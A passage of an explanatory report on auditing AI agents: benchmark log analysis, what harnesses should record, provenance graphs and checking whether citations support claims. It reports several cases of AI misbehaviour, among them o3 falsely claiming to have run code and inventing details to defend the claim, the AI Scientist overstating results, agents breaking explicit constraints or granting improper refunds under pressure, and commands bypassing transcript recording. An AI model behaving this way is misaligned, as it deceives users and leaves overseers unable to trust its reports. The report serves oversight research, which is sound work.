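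Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the sentence theory. In under half an hour, the model worked out that the NSA had generated the seeds with drand48, an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, rather than from a sentence.

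In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes verifying this with his own version of the algorithm. It starts drand48 from a particular second, takes the output twenty bytes at a time, and tries each group as a seed until one gives an acceptable curve. If it starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd group is the published seed of the P-256 curve.

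This convinced people because a match was so unlikely to happen by chance. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so trying 10,000 seeds for each second gives about 2³⁹ candidates. A seed has 160 bits, so the chance that a given seed would turn up among them by accident is about 1 in 2¹²¹. If Solinas had hashed a sentence, a match would have been practically impossible. We can therefore tell from the seeds how the NSA made them, and this evidence outweighs the recollection of the man who was there.

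The match also makes a backdoor much less plausible. Two cryptographers, Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, had described a technique that could have exploited 70 bits of freedom in the choice of a seed. Valsorda calculates that the NSA had barely 30 bits, even if it could pick any second in 1997–98 and any of the first sixteen candidates. His program accepts 21 seeds from the relevant starting times, but only 10 of them were published, and he found no good explanation for why the others were rejected. He suggests that a bug in the original software may have been responsible.

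Anyone can now repeat the calculation without trusting Anthropic or Claude. It establishes how the NSA generated the seeds, but it is much weaker evidence of how Claude discovered the method. The model presumably did not look up the answer, since the bounty had gone unclaimed for three years. But Valsorda credits ten people at Anthropic with the solution, and Cook describes the search as a lot of brute force with some cleverness in deciding what to try. If one of the ten had suggested the clock, the seeds would still match. Faridi reports that the employee left the sentence theory out of the prompt, which can't be checked without seeing the prompt.

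### Whether better benchmarks would be enough

Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that testers still need to read logs because benchmarks will, in practice, contain unforeseen shortcuts, particularly in long tasks where it may be unclear what counts as success. They accept that, in theory, testers who can plant facts and close off leaks could improve their benchmarks instead.

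A study of 13 models on τ-bench's airline tasks used both scores and logs to find faulty tasks. The researchers first used the scores alone to look for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and on which stronger models did relatively worse. They then had language models examine the logs, checked each question by hand, and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine were inconsistent with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

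Without the faulty tasks, the average chance that an agent would pass a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply an average of only about 1.6% on the discarded half of the test, so removing it nearly doubled the score. Since the search began with low success rates, the team may also have discarded a few tasks that were merely difficult. This probably didn't happen often, because another group had independently found many of the same faults.

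The team made the benchmark better, but needed logs to do it. The repaired version can rank models by their final answers until an agent finds another flaw to exploit.

A benchmark can sometimes measure behaviour too, if its tasks are chosen to test it. Kirgis and colleagues selected 13 tasks in which the customer pushes the agent to break the policy, and used a language model to find the cases where the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had similar reliability scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The researchers used logs, but an improper refund also appears in the database, so a test made up only of such tasks could have measured much the same thing from outcomes.

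The objection therefore holds for a developer comparing models on a task with known shortcuts, provided that every failure that matters shows up in the final state. Someone on a fixed budget may then do better to buy more test runs, an option Kirgis and colleagues also consider. But if the two processes succeed equally often, more runs do not help distinguish them. A better benchmark also does not help anyone explain a run that has already happened, since the hospital cannot plant a fact in a question that a doctor asked last week.

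### Whether only outcomes matter

Some people object that "a win is a win". In their view, success by a shortcut nobody foresaw is itself a sign of ability, and evaluators should not dictate which route an agent takes. Evaluators who care about costly or dangerous actions, they add, can test for those separately.

This is right when the output can be checked on its own and the only decision is whether to rely on it. A bank choosing an elliptic curve has no reason to care whether Claude had a hint. It is also right for a security team that wants to know whether an attacker's agent could get into its network. The team would be foolish to discount a way in that works because the test's designer had intended a different one.

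Kirgis and colleagues reply that the objection confuses evaluation with deployment. A benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if its surroundings changed slightly. An agent can fix a benchmark bug by looking up the later fix in the repository's history, but a company that buys the agent will mostly have bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

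How an agent succeeds matters when deciding whether to let it act on its own, even if it would keep succeeding. Rasheed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 12 models that measures how often agents violate explicit constraints in pursuit of a good outcome. The rates range from 1.3% to 71.4%, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview the highest. This benchmark is one of the separate tests the objection calls for, but it covers only the constraints its designers chose, which are unlikely to include a hospital's rule about press material.

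The outcome also cannot show who deserves credit in either the enzyme dispute or the Yang–Mills case, where the committee accepted the proof but objected to how OpenAI had credited earlier work.

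## Recording what the agent did

To explain a run that is already over, an investigator needs records, and somebody must have decided to keep them before it began.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between actions that appear in the log and actions that an auditor can reconstruct. If the log of a database query holds only the tool's name and the time, the auditor can tell that the agent queried the database, but not what it asked for or what the database returned.

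A missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. Nian and colleagues allow three results when an auditor compares a log with a rule: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or there is not enough information in the log to tell. If the check requires a field that none of the relevant records contains, the result is the third, however many events the log holds. To check the hospital's rule against taking clinical figures from press material, an auditor needs the address of every page the agent opened. The developers should start from the rules somebody may want to check and use them to decide which fields to record.

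### What to record

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual contents of a log: model inputs, model outputs, interactions with the environment, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. Reconstructing a run requires most of these in full, plus a few things that ordinary logs tend to leave out.

| Item | What to keep | What goes wrong without it |
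|---|---|---|
| Instructions | System prompt, user's request and any policy text, with version numbers | Nobody can establish which rules applied |
| Model and settings | Exact model name, sampling settings, available tools, harness version | A rerun may test a different system |
| Retrieval | The query and the exact text it returned | Readers check a page that has since changed |
| Tool calls | All arguments, results and error messages | A forbidden source looks like a permitted one |
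| Memory | Every read and write, and which run wrote each item | A false item has no traceable origin |
| Messages between agents | Sender, recipient and full text | The log shows who acted but not who asked |
| Approvals and retries | Blocked attempts, what the reviewer saw, the decision | A retry after a refusal looks like a first attempt |
| Output and grade | Final message, changed files or data, the grader's rule and decision | Nobody can recheck the score |

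Error messages belong in the record because the model reads them too. Dubois and colleagues give the example of AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests. Its error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed that this was a test. Researchers discovered this only later.

To show why it is useful to record approvals, Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions, but not that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, that the agent changed the text and tried again, or that a person approved the second version. An auditor with this log can't tell whether the agent followed the policy throughout or tried to get around it.

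### Where to record it

The best place to record most of this is the harness, because its entry for a tool call comes from the code that executed the call. The agent's own account is text from the model, which can write that it ran a program even if it didn't.

Transluce's *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 repeatedly told users it had run Python programs for them, although the version tested had no tool for running code. In one conversation, it said it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro. When users questioned such claims, the model often invented more details to defend them. Anyone with the harness's log could have refuted these claims at once, since the log would contain no tool calls.

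The harness can miss things too, so a second recorder is useful where mistakes would be serious. For example, the hospital's network proxy can log every address the agent contacts. If the proxy's log shows a visit to a press page and the harness's log has no matching tool call, the agent reached the page by a route that the harness does not cover. The memory store and the grader can also keep logs, as long as all the recorders label their entries with the same run number.

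### One run as six records

In run C at the hospital, the agent took its figure from a press summary and cited a trial report it had never opened. A harness that records everything would leave something like this:

| No. | Written by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harness | The doctor's question, the system prompt with the rule on press material, the model's exact name and settings |
| 2 | Harness | The model's request for a search, with the query |
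| 3 | Harness | The search result: titles and addresses of the trial report and a press summary, without any figures |
| 4 | Harness | The model's request to open the press summary, and the full text of the page, including "14%" |
| 5 | Harness | The complete prompt for the last model call, and the answer "14%" with a citation of the trial report |
| 6 | Grader | Expected "14%", received "14%", pass |

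Search tools often return a few lines from each document. If those lines had included the report's 14%, the agent could have taken the figure from the report without opening it. An investigator can rule this out because the harness kept the exact text of the search results in record 3.

The records make a breach likely but do not prove it, since the model might have produced the figure from its training without using the press page it opened. The finding that the agent never opened the report is based on the absence of a record, so it is reliable only if the harness recorded every page the agent opened.

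### Nine relations between the records

To turn a chronological list of records like these six into provenance, Wang and colleagues connect its items with nine relations in four families. They first split some of the records. Record 4, for instance, becomes a tool call, which is an event, and the text of a page, which is content that can be compared with other content.

| Family | Relation | Meaning | Origin of the link |
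|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Use | The harness supplied an item to a step | Instrumented |
| Procedural | Generate | A step produced an item | Instrumented |
| Procedural | Update | A new item replaced an old one in the same place, such as a memory slot | Instrumented if the store keeps versions, otherwise inferred |
| Causal | Trigger | An item or step caused another step to happen at all | Instrumented if the harness started the step in response to an event, otherwise inferred |
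| Causal | Depend-on | A step would have gone differently if an item or earlier step had been absent or different | Inferred |
| Content derivation | Derive | One item's content is a copy, summary or other transformation of another's | Inferred or declared |
| Semantic support | Support | One item's content justifies a claim or a step | Inferred or declared |
| Semantic support | Contradict | The contents of two items cannot both hold | Inferred or declared |
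| Semantic support | Invalidate | Later evidence of at least equal authority makes an earlier claim, plan or memory unusable | Inferred or declared |

The harness can log use and generation as they happen, but somebody has to infer dependence and judge support.

It is easy to confuse using a document with depending on it. A step may use ten passages but depend on only one of them. Software that draws an arrow from every retrieved document to the answer would draw one from the trial report in both run A, where the answer depends on the report, and run B, where it does not.

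An answer can also derive from a source that does not support it. If an agent misreads the table and reports 41%, its answer derives from the report, but the report does not support that figure. Wang and colleagues leave out any relation for one step following another, because the order of two steps does not show that the later one depended on the earlier.

### Where to spend an audit budget

The origin of each relation affects what a developer should pay for. Wang and colleagues consider an agent with tools and a lasting memory, whose operator expects an auditor to someday need to reconstruct why it took some action. They recommend logging each step rather than each token (the word fragments a model reads and writes), even if the budget allows the finer detail. They would spend the money saved on the means to replay a run and a procedure for people to judge support.

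They argue that an ordinary log of steps already captures the relations of use and generation. A more detailed log adds no other relations, so it can't show dependence or support. To test for dependence, the operator needs a harness that can restart a run from a saved point with one item changed. Establishing support takes annotators, a threshold fixed in advance, and a report of how often the annotators agreed.

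In the hospital example, a token-level log would show when the model wrote the "1" and the "4", but the log would look much the same for runs A and B. With a replay, the investigator could change the table in the saved report to 11% and repeat the final model call. If the agent then answers "11%", it was reading the report. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the investigator needs to repeat the call several times with the change and several times without it.

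This is a good argument about what each record can contain, but Wang and colleagues did not test it by giving two audit teams the same budget. Logs organized by step should still be detailed. Wang and colleagues say that high-impact tool use may require tracing each argument passed to the tool separately, since who receives a payment matters as much as whether the agent made one. Some audits need no replay. If the hospital only wants to know whether its agent opens press pages, a complete list of addresses is enough.

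Replay also becomes impossible once the provider withdraws the model. An auditor can still reconstruct the run but can't test what caused what.

### Formats in use

The simplest format is a flat transcript, a file with every message and tool result in order. It is easy to read and is often enough for one short run. But the reader has to work out which results each step used, and the transcript may not identify who took each action. In the public airline records that Liu examined, the grader's steps appeared in the agent's list of actions.

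Companies that run agents as a service more often use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software. It records each operation as a span with a start, an end and usually a parent span, so a whole run forms a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* standardize field names for model calls, retrieval and tools. They have separate fields for the model requested and the model that produced the response, because a request for "gpt-4" may go to "gpt-4-0613". *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for the agent's name and version.

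The conventions were still unfinished in late 2026. The project moved them to a separate repository in June, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026) found no official release there by 21 August. On 4 December, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) reported that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", so field names could change. Companies are adopting the format anyway. In October, Anthropic added a public beta feature to its developer platform that exports OpenTelemetry traces, according to *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026).

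The default settings matter more for provenance than the unfinished status does. OpenTelemetry recommends that software not capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the developer opts in, and capturing tool arguments and results is also optional. With those defaults, run A and run C at the hospital would leave almost the same trace: a model call, a search, another model call, a tool that opens a page, and a last model call. The token counts might differ a little, but neither trace would show which page the agent opened.

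There are good reasons for these defaults. Holloran points out that prompts contain personal data and can exceed the size limits of monitoring systems, and that a monitoring company probably has looser access controls than the developer's own database. For live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access rules, and putting a reference to it in the span. But the same document lists a common format for these references as work still to be done. It also specifies only an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document, so a trace can follow the convention without containing the text that the model read.

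*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) starts from provenance instead of monitoring, and extends the W3C's scheme with types for AI agents, tool executions, model calls, prompts and responses. Each model call links to its prompt, its response and the model with its settings, and each tool execution links to the model calls that informed it. To capture this, a developer adds one line of code above each tool and wraps the model in a recording layer.

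Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A physics model predicts how different settings would affect the coming layers, and an agent built on GPT-4o chooses which settings to use. Each choice feeds into the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so one early mistake can affect many later layers. A researcher can use the graph to trace a bad layer back to the prompt behind it. The work is a demonstration, because the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

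Souza and colleagues want to use the graph to find which input led an agent to a decision. The graph can list what the agent received before it decided, which narrows the search considerably. But its links mostly record that the agent used an input, so finding the input that changed the decision would still require a replay.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, writes a log designed for evaluations. It stores the task, the model and its settings, and each test question's input, output and target answer. It also groups events into nested spans, much as OpenTelemetry does. The log is well suited to checking a score because the answer and the target are in the same file. Dubois and colleagues used such logs to build a searchable collection of 1,247 transcripts from four models. However, Inspect has no link for support, and a hospital's live agent would not normally run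 inside testing software.

No format in this group records dependence or support by itself. For a live agent like the hospital's, OpenTelemetry spans with the full content in protected storage are probably the practical choice. An investigator can build a graph from them later, but can't recover text that wasn't stored.

### What recording costs

Recording adds little delay. Nian and colleagues cite a program called Aegis, which intercepts each tool call, checks it against a policy and stores a protected record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 tool calls would lose about two seconds over a run that lasts minutes or hours, because each model call takes between 1 and 30 seconds.

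Storage can be a bigger problem because the harness sends the whole conversation again with every model call. If an agent makes 200 model calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, the final conversation contains 200,000 tokens, but the 200 prompts together contain 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or 20.1 million. Storing every prompt in full therefore takes about a hundred times as much space as storing each message once.

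Inspect has removed such repeated messages since version 0.3.206. Inspect's *Log Files* warns that JSON logs take up substantially more disk space than logs in the default format and can be slow to display above 50 megabytes.

Setting up the recording may well be a bigger burden than either. Each framework for building agents has its own internal structure, so someone has to find where to attach the recorder and keep it working as the framework changes. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), this takes substantial engineering time for each new framework. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the result.

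### How capture fails

Sometimes the agent takes actions that the harness does not record. An agent with access to a command line can write a script that downloads ten pages, and the harness may log only one command. Software bugs can also leave actions unrecorded. Inspect's changelog, for example, lists a fix to stop agents' commands from bypassing transcript recording. A typical sign of unrecorded actions is a precise, obscure fact in the answer that appears in no recorded result, although the model may have remembered it.

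A log can also contain more than the model read. When a conversation grows too long, many harnesses drop or summarize the older messages. The transcript still includes the trial report, but the prompt for the final call may not, so the harness should save each prompt as the model received it. A log can contain less than the model read if the recording software shortens messages, as OpenTelemetry allows.

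Token counts can reveal dropped messages. In a loop that only adds text, the input should grow with every call, so a fall in the count suggests that the harness has removed something. But an investigator has to know whether the count includes tokens cached from earlier calls. Holloran explains that OpenAI's input figure includes them and Anthropic's basic input figure does not, so Anthropic's figure can fall sharply even when the prompt has grown.

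Web pages can change after the agent has read them. If the harness saved only the address and a figure the agent reported is no longer on the page, an investigator can't tell whether the publisher removed it or the agent made it up. An archived copy may help if it dates from around the time the agent read the page, but many pages show different content to different visitors. The harness can avoid this problem by saving the text when the agent reads it.

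The provider may withhold part of the run. In Codex, for example, the operator can read only a summary of the reasoning. An output token count far higher than the visible text would require often indicates hidden reasoning. The operator can store the encrypted reasoning in case the provider later agrees to decrypt it.

Memory from earlier sessions causes a similar gap. Suppose the hospital's agent noted "14%" in its memory in March, after reading a press page, and repeated the figure to a doctor in June. The June log shows a read from memory and nothing forbidden. If a read has no matching write in the same run, the investigator knows to look for an earlier run, but this only helps if the memory store kept the origin of each item and nobody has deleted the March log.

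Whole runs can also be missing from the record. Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces to save money. Dubois and colleagues recommend removing incomplete runs before an analysis, which is sensible for comparing models. But someone investigating an accident should keep them, because a run that crashed halfway may have changed a database before it stopped.

It is also hard to tell whether something did not happen or the harness did not record it. If a log contains no approval, nobody may have given one, or someone may have given it in a system that keeps no log. Nian and colleagues suggest that the harness could mark the beginning and end of every phase, including an approval phase in which nobody was asked to approve anything. They regard measuring such gaps as an open problem.

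If no log survives, some information may remain in the output. Nian and colleagues describe a method for groups of agents that slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can estimate which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test without agent identifiers, its attribution score was only 22% to 24%, though competing methods scored no more than about 4%. The operator has to install the method before the run, and it can't recover the tool calls or the pages the text was based on.

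## Linking each claim to the evidence that supports it

Suppose the hospital's agent writes a ten-page review instead of a single figure, and the harness saves the full text of everything the agent reads. If the review makes 40 claims and the agent opened 60 documents, there are 2,400 possible pairs of claim and document. The log records which documents were in the prompt when the model wrote each paragraph, but not which of them support which claim, so someone has to compare the review with the documents to find out.

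Rasheed and colleagues give an example of this problem. The AI Scientist, an agent that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them, was asked to make neural network training more efficient without losing accuracy. Its new method raised accuracy but needed 23% more computing operations and 18% more time. In its paper, the agent still claimed to have improved training efficiency. The logs contained the code and results, but independent evaluators spent hours working through them to establish that the evidence contradicted the main claim.

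### From a report to a list of judgments

The first step is to split the output into single claims, because one sentence can contain several that need different evidence. Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *ProvenanceTrace*, use the example of a sentence that gives a company's revenue and net income for a quarter. They split it into two claims and repeat the company and the quarter in each, so a reader can check either one alone. SourceCheckup, a tool for checking medical answers, uses a language model to split them. The prompt, printed in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), contains instructions to list distinct medical facts and ignore remarks about the answer's own limitations. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) similarly discards sentences that need no citation.

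Splitting a sentence into claims that are too small can make it appear supported when it isn't. For example, a tool might split "the treatment reduced the symptom by 14% in patients over sixty" into "the treatment reduced the symptom by 14%" and "the trial included patients over sixty". A report of a 14% reduction across patients of all ages supports both parts but not the original sentence.

The next step is to find the passage that supports each claim, starting with the source the agent cited. If the claim is about the agent's own work, such as "all tests pass", the evidence is an artifact like the saved test output. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, instructs judges to give two verdicts, one on whether the original citation supports the claim and one on whether all the available evidence does. A supporting passage found elsewhere counts only toward the second, so if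 the trial report lacks the figure but another paper has it, the claim is supported even though the original citation fails.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the citation attached to a claim was the most frequent source of support, at 30–46%. But for a substantial number of claims, the support was in a page the agent had cited elsewhere in the same answer, or in a search result it had never cited. A checker can't find the uncited results from the answer alone, so the log is useful for those claims. Wang and colleagues call it a citation error when the agent cites a source that does not support the claim, and an attribution gap when a source supports the claim but the agent does not cite it.

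Someone then has to judge each pair by a rule fixed in advance. The rule in *Dr.Credit* (2026) gives 2 points if the source directly supports every material part of the claim, including important qualifiers, and contradicts none. It gives 1 point if the source supports at least one part, and 0 otherwise. This rule is easy to apply, but it gives 0 both to a source that refutes the whole claim and to one on a different subject. An auditor would want to distinguish these cases, so a separate verdict for contradiction, as in *CompareDR*, is better.

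*CompareDR* also warns against treating a page that nobody could open as a contradiction. Such pages are common. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) could not retrieve about 15% of the web addresses listed by the AI search tools they audited for *DeepTRACE*. Wang and colleagues also point out that two different figures need not contradict each other if they refer to different dates or levels of detail.

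### Whether the judges agree

Two people who apply the same rule will sometimes disagree, and so will two models. Raw agreement can make this look better than it is. Suppose two judges each label 90% of the claims as supported. Even if they chose their labels at random, they would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

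If these judges agree on 90% of the claims, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.44.

*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) tested AI-written situation reports for humanitarian work, and its result depended on the choice of statistic. The researchers had planned to require agreement of at least 0.7 between judge models and human labels but had not specified the measure. All four judge models reached 0.7 in raw agreement, but only one reached it in κ.

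A judge can also be good at one task and poor at another. *GANDR* (2026) compared an automated checker of legal claims with two people trained in law. The checker flagged 87.5% of the claims that the people found doubtful, and 80.2% of its flags were right. But when choosing among four labels (supported, partial, unsupported and miscited), it matched the people only 45.8% of the time, with a κ of 0.275. The checker would be useful for deciding which claims a lawyer should read, but its counts of "miscited" citations would be close to useless.

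A judge model did better in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers. Two human annotators agreed with each other at a κ of 0.853, and the judge model agreed with them at 0.858 and 0.810. However, another judge model agreed with the first at only 0.647, so using a different judge could have noticeably changed the published rates. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that automated judges can help with triage, but that high-stakes judgments need a human rubric. The hospital could have a model screen all 40 claims, and a doctor read every claim it flags, every claim that affects treatment, and a random sample of the rest to see what the model missed.

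### The support view of a run

Once these judgments exist, an auditor can draw a graph of only the evidence and the claims. Wang and colleagues derive it from the graph of the whole run and call the operation a projection. The projection keeps four of the full graph's nine relations (support, contradiction, invalidation and derivation) and drops the other five (use, generation, triggering, dependence and updating). It also drops details such as who acted, with which permissions and after how many retries.

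The projection also adds links that are not in the larger graph. If content could have flowed from an item to a claim through at least one recorded step, and no support or invalidation link joins the two, the projection adds a "support candidate" link. In run C, the harness put the press summary in the prompt and the model then wrote "14%", so the view would contain a candidate link from the summary to the answer until somebody compared them. A candidate link means only that the item could have contributed to the claim, not that it did or that it justifies the claim.

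An agent's own citation counts as a declared support link, so a false citation prevents the candidate link that would have drawn attention to the claim and the cited evidence. Anyone using the view to find unchecked claims therefore has to check the declared links too.

Wang and colleagues work through a run with 20 links. A retrieved passage and a memory item both support an intermediate claim. The agent uses the claim to fill in a tool's parameter, and the tool's output supports the final answer. New evidence then contradicts the memory item and invalidates the claim. The projection keeps 7 links, drops 13 and adds 4 candidate links. One candidate link runs from the contradicted memory item to the final answer, so an auditor can see that the error may have spread. But the projection no longer shows that the invalidated claim triggered the tool call, which a safety investigator would look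 for.

Different runs can therefore share one support view. Suppose one agent opens a restricted trial report with its own account, and another opens it with a stolen password after being denied access three times. If both make the same claims from the same table, their support views are identical, because the projection removes the permissions and the denials. The view can show whether an agent's claims have support, but nobody can reconstruct the run from it.

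### Measuring how easy a report is to audit

Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures for a research agent's report. They assume a graph that connects sources to claims through reasoning steps, and a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly a source implies a claim. The last column shows the formulas applied to an example they constructed.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to sources / all claims | 1/3 = 0.33 |
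| Provenance soundness | Citation pairs scoring above a threshold / all citation pairs | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts the agent reports / all conflicts in the evidence | 0/2 = 0 |
| Audit effort | Expert minutes spent on a sample of claims / claims in the sample | Not given |

In the example, an agent investigates whether language models answer long questions more accurately when they can retrieve documents. It finds four sources and makes three claims: that retrieval raises accuracy by 14–18%, that it is the preferred design for all factual tasks, and that the gains hold across model sizes and domains. Only the first claim has a complete path to its sources. One of the agent's four citations scores above the threshold of 0.5. Two sources conflict with its claims, and it mentions neither conflict.

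The paper describes the 0.25 inconsistently. The figure caption explains it as one valid citation pair out of four, which matches the formula. The main text explains it as one of four claims having a complete path, but there are only three claims, and complete paths are counted under coverage. The example's conflicts don't quite fit the formula either, because it counts disagreements between two sources and both conflicts are between a source and a claim.

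A second, transparent agent scores 1.0 on the first three measures in the same example. Rasheed and colleagues invented both agents to illustrate the formulas, so the comparison is not evidence of how much a real system would improve.

Contradiction transparency will probably be the hardest of the four to measure, because somebody has to find all the conflicts in the sources before calculating what share the agent reported. Measuring audit effort requires timing experts as they check claims. Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources behind a claim as an easier alternative, but one link to a 300-page report can take longer to check than links to three short abstracts.

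They also answer several objections, including that such graphs cost too much to maintain. They cite systems in which graphs lowered an agent's costs or improved its reasoning, and argue that automated checks take milliseconds per claim while careless reports take up hours of experts' time. The point about experts' time is persuasive. The cited systems are less relevant because they use graphs to help an agent remember and solve tasks, not to judge whether a source supports a claim, which is the expensive part. *DeepTRACE* needed about 80,000 such judgments, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used a model to make them because human annotation would have cost too much.

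Another objection is that timestamped logs are easy to keep and already make a run traceable. Rasheed and colleagues reply that logs lack links between claims and evidence, and again cite the AI Scientist as an example. An investigator can add these links later, however, if the log contains the full texts. The proposed graph would also store the agent's reasoning steps, though these are only the model's own account of how it reasoned.

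### Building the links automatically

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) has a second agent, the tracer, build such a graph while a coding agent works. The prototype uses six hooks in Codex, which run a program at the start of the session, at the user's prompt, before and after a tool call, at a request for permission, and at the end of the agent's turn. Each hook saves the event's details and copies the transcript if one is available. Some actions can bypass the hooks, so Kim and colleagues use them to follow the session almost live and rely on the transcript for the complete record.

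The graph has three layers. A fixed program produces the lowest one by sorting the transcript into trace records and noting any lines it does not recognize. The tracer then groups related records into evidence nodes, such as a command with its output, or a file the agent changed. Finally it groups these into workflow nodes, which represent phases like inspecting data, carrying out the work, validating it or making a claim. Six types of link connect the nodes:

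| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Frames | A requirement or plan sets the context for later work |
| Uses | A piece of work takes a file or other resource as input |
| Produces | A piece of work creates or changes something |
| Informs | A result shapes a later analysis, plan or action |
| Checked by | A later step tests a change or result |
| Supports | Evidence justifies a claim or a decision |

None of the six records that evidence contradicts a claim, an odd omission in a tool for auditors.

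Kim and colleagues tried LEDGER on two sessions with GPT-5.5. In the first, the agent cleaned a file of hourly air-quality readings and described the daily pattern of the main pollutants. Its first script failed because a software package was missing, so it patched the script, ran it again and checked the results. A reviewer could follow the links from the reported pattern to the plot and the tables, and then to the failed command and the repair. The same part of the graph showed a table of missing readings, which helps a reviewer judge whether the data were good enough for the conclusion.

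In the second session, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, that finds a shortest path visiting given points in order. After the first version passed its tests, the agent checked how the library's existing functions treat missing points, then added a safeguard and a test for it. The finished code is a single function, and the agent's final message reported one passing test run, but the graph records the two stages separately, so a reviewer can see which test covered which behaviour.

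Everything above the trace records is a model's interpretation, and Kim and colleagues say the tracer's choices "can be incomplete, unstable, or wrong". A "supports" link is therefore another model's judgment, made without a fixed threshold or a measured rate of agreement. The dashboard partly makes up for this by letting reviewers open the original records and the tracer's own model calls. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers find more errors with the graph. They also did not test whether tracing the same session twice would produce the same links, which they leave to future work.

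*ProvenanceTrace*, from the AI company Domyn, applies automatic linking on a larger scale. It stores the source material or the agents' logs, searches them for the five best passages for each claim, and uses a model to decide whether those passages support it. It applies stricter checks of value, unit and scale to claims with numbers. Saxena and colleagues tested it on 840 runs of a financial system with eight specialized agents, and on 723 runs of general questions with Wikipedia as the evidence. ProvenanceTrace found support for 87.4% of 23,093 financial claims and 69.6% of 3,082 general ones.

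Saxena and colleagues present this as a feasibility study, and the figures should be read only as evidence of feasibility. They compared the system with no other method, did not test its parts separately, and did not check the judgments, which Domyn's own model made, against human ones. In the financial test, the evidence also included text that the agents had generated, so the system could count an early agent's mistake as support for a later agent's claim. In the Wikipedia test, the system counted the other 30.4% of claims as hallucinations, but some may be true claims whose evidence the search did not find.

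The study does show that checking can be slow. A Wikipedia run took 161 seconds on average, mostly for verification. With about four claims per run, that is close to 40 seconds per claim.

### How often citations fail

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a tool called SourceCheckup to test whether the sources that models cite support their medical statements. It found that 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their own sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement. The study covered five models, 1,200 medical questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources, according to Stanford HAI's summary, *Generating Medical Errors*. The tool agreed with a consensus of three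 doctors 88% of the time, according to the 2024 preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*

The two rates for GPT-4o also suggest that errors cluster within answers. If each answer had five statements and errors were independent, only 17% of answers would be fully supported, but slightly more than half were. A few bad sources probably each cause errors in several statements.

For *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public systems and reported the results as of August 2025. For each answer they built two grids of statements against sources, one showing which sources the system cited for each statement and the other showing which sources supported it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that appear in both grids. A statement is unsupported if none of the listed sources backs it, whether or not the system cited one. These are the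 results for the deep research modes, which search at length and write long reports:

| System | Relevant statements without support | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| YouChat | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The paper's text gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3% instead of 50.3%. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. Its reports averaged 30 statements and about six citations, so 58% accuracy means three or four good citations per report. Yet almost none of its relevant statements had support. Either most of the good citations were attached to statements the judge considered irrelevant, which seems unlikely, or one of the measures is unreliable. The judge's verdicts correlated with human ones at only 0.62. GPT-5 probably did much better than the others, but the exact percentages are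 doubtful.

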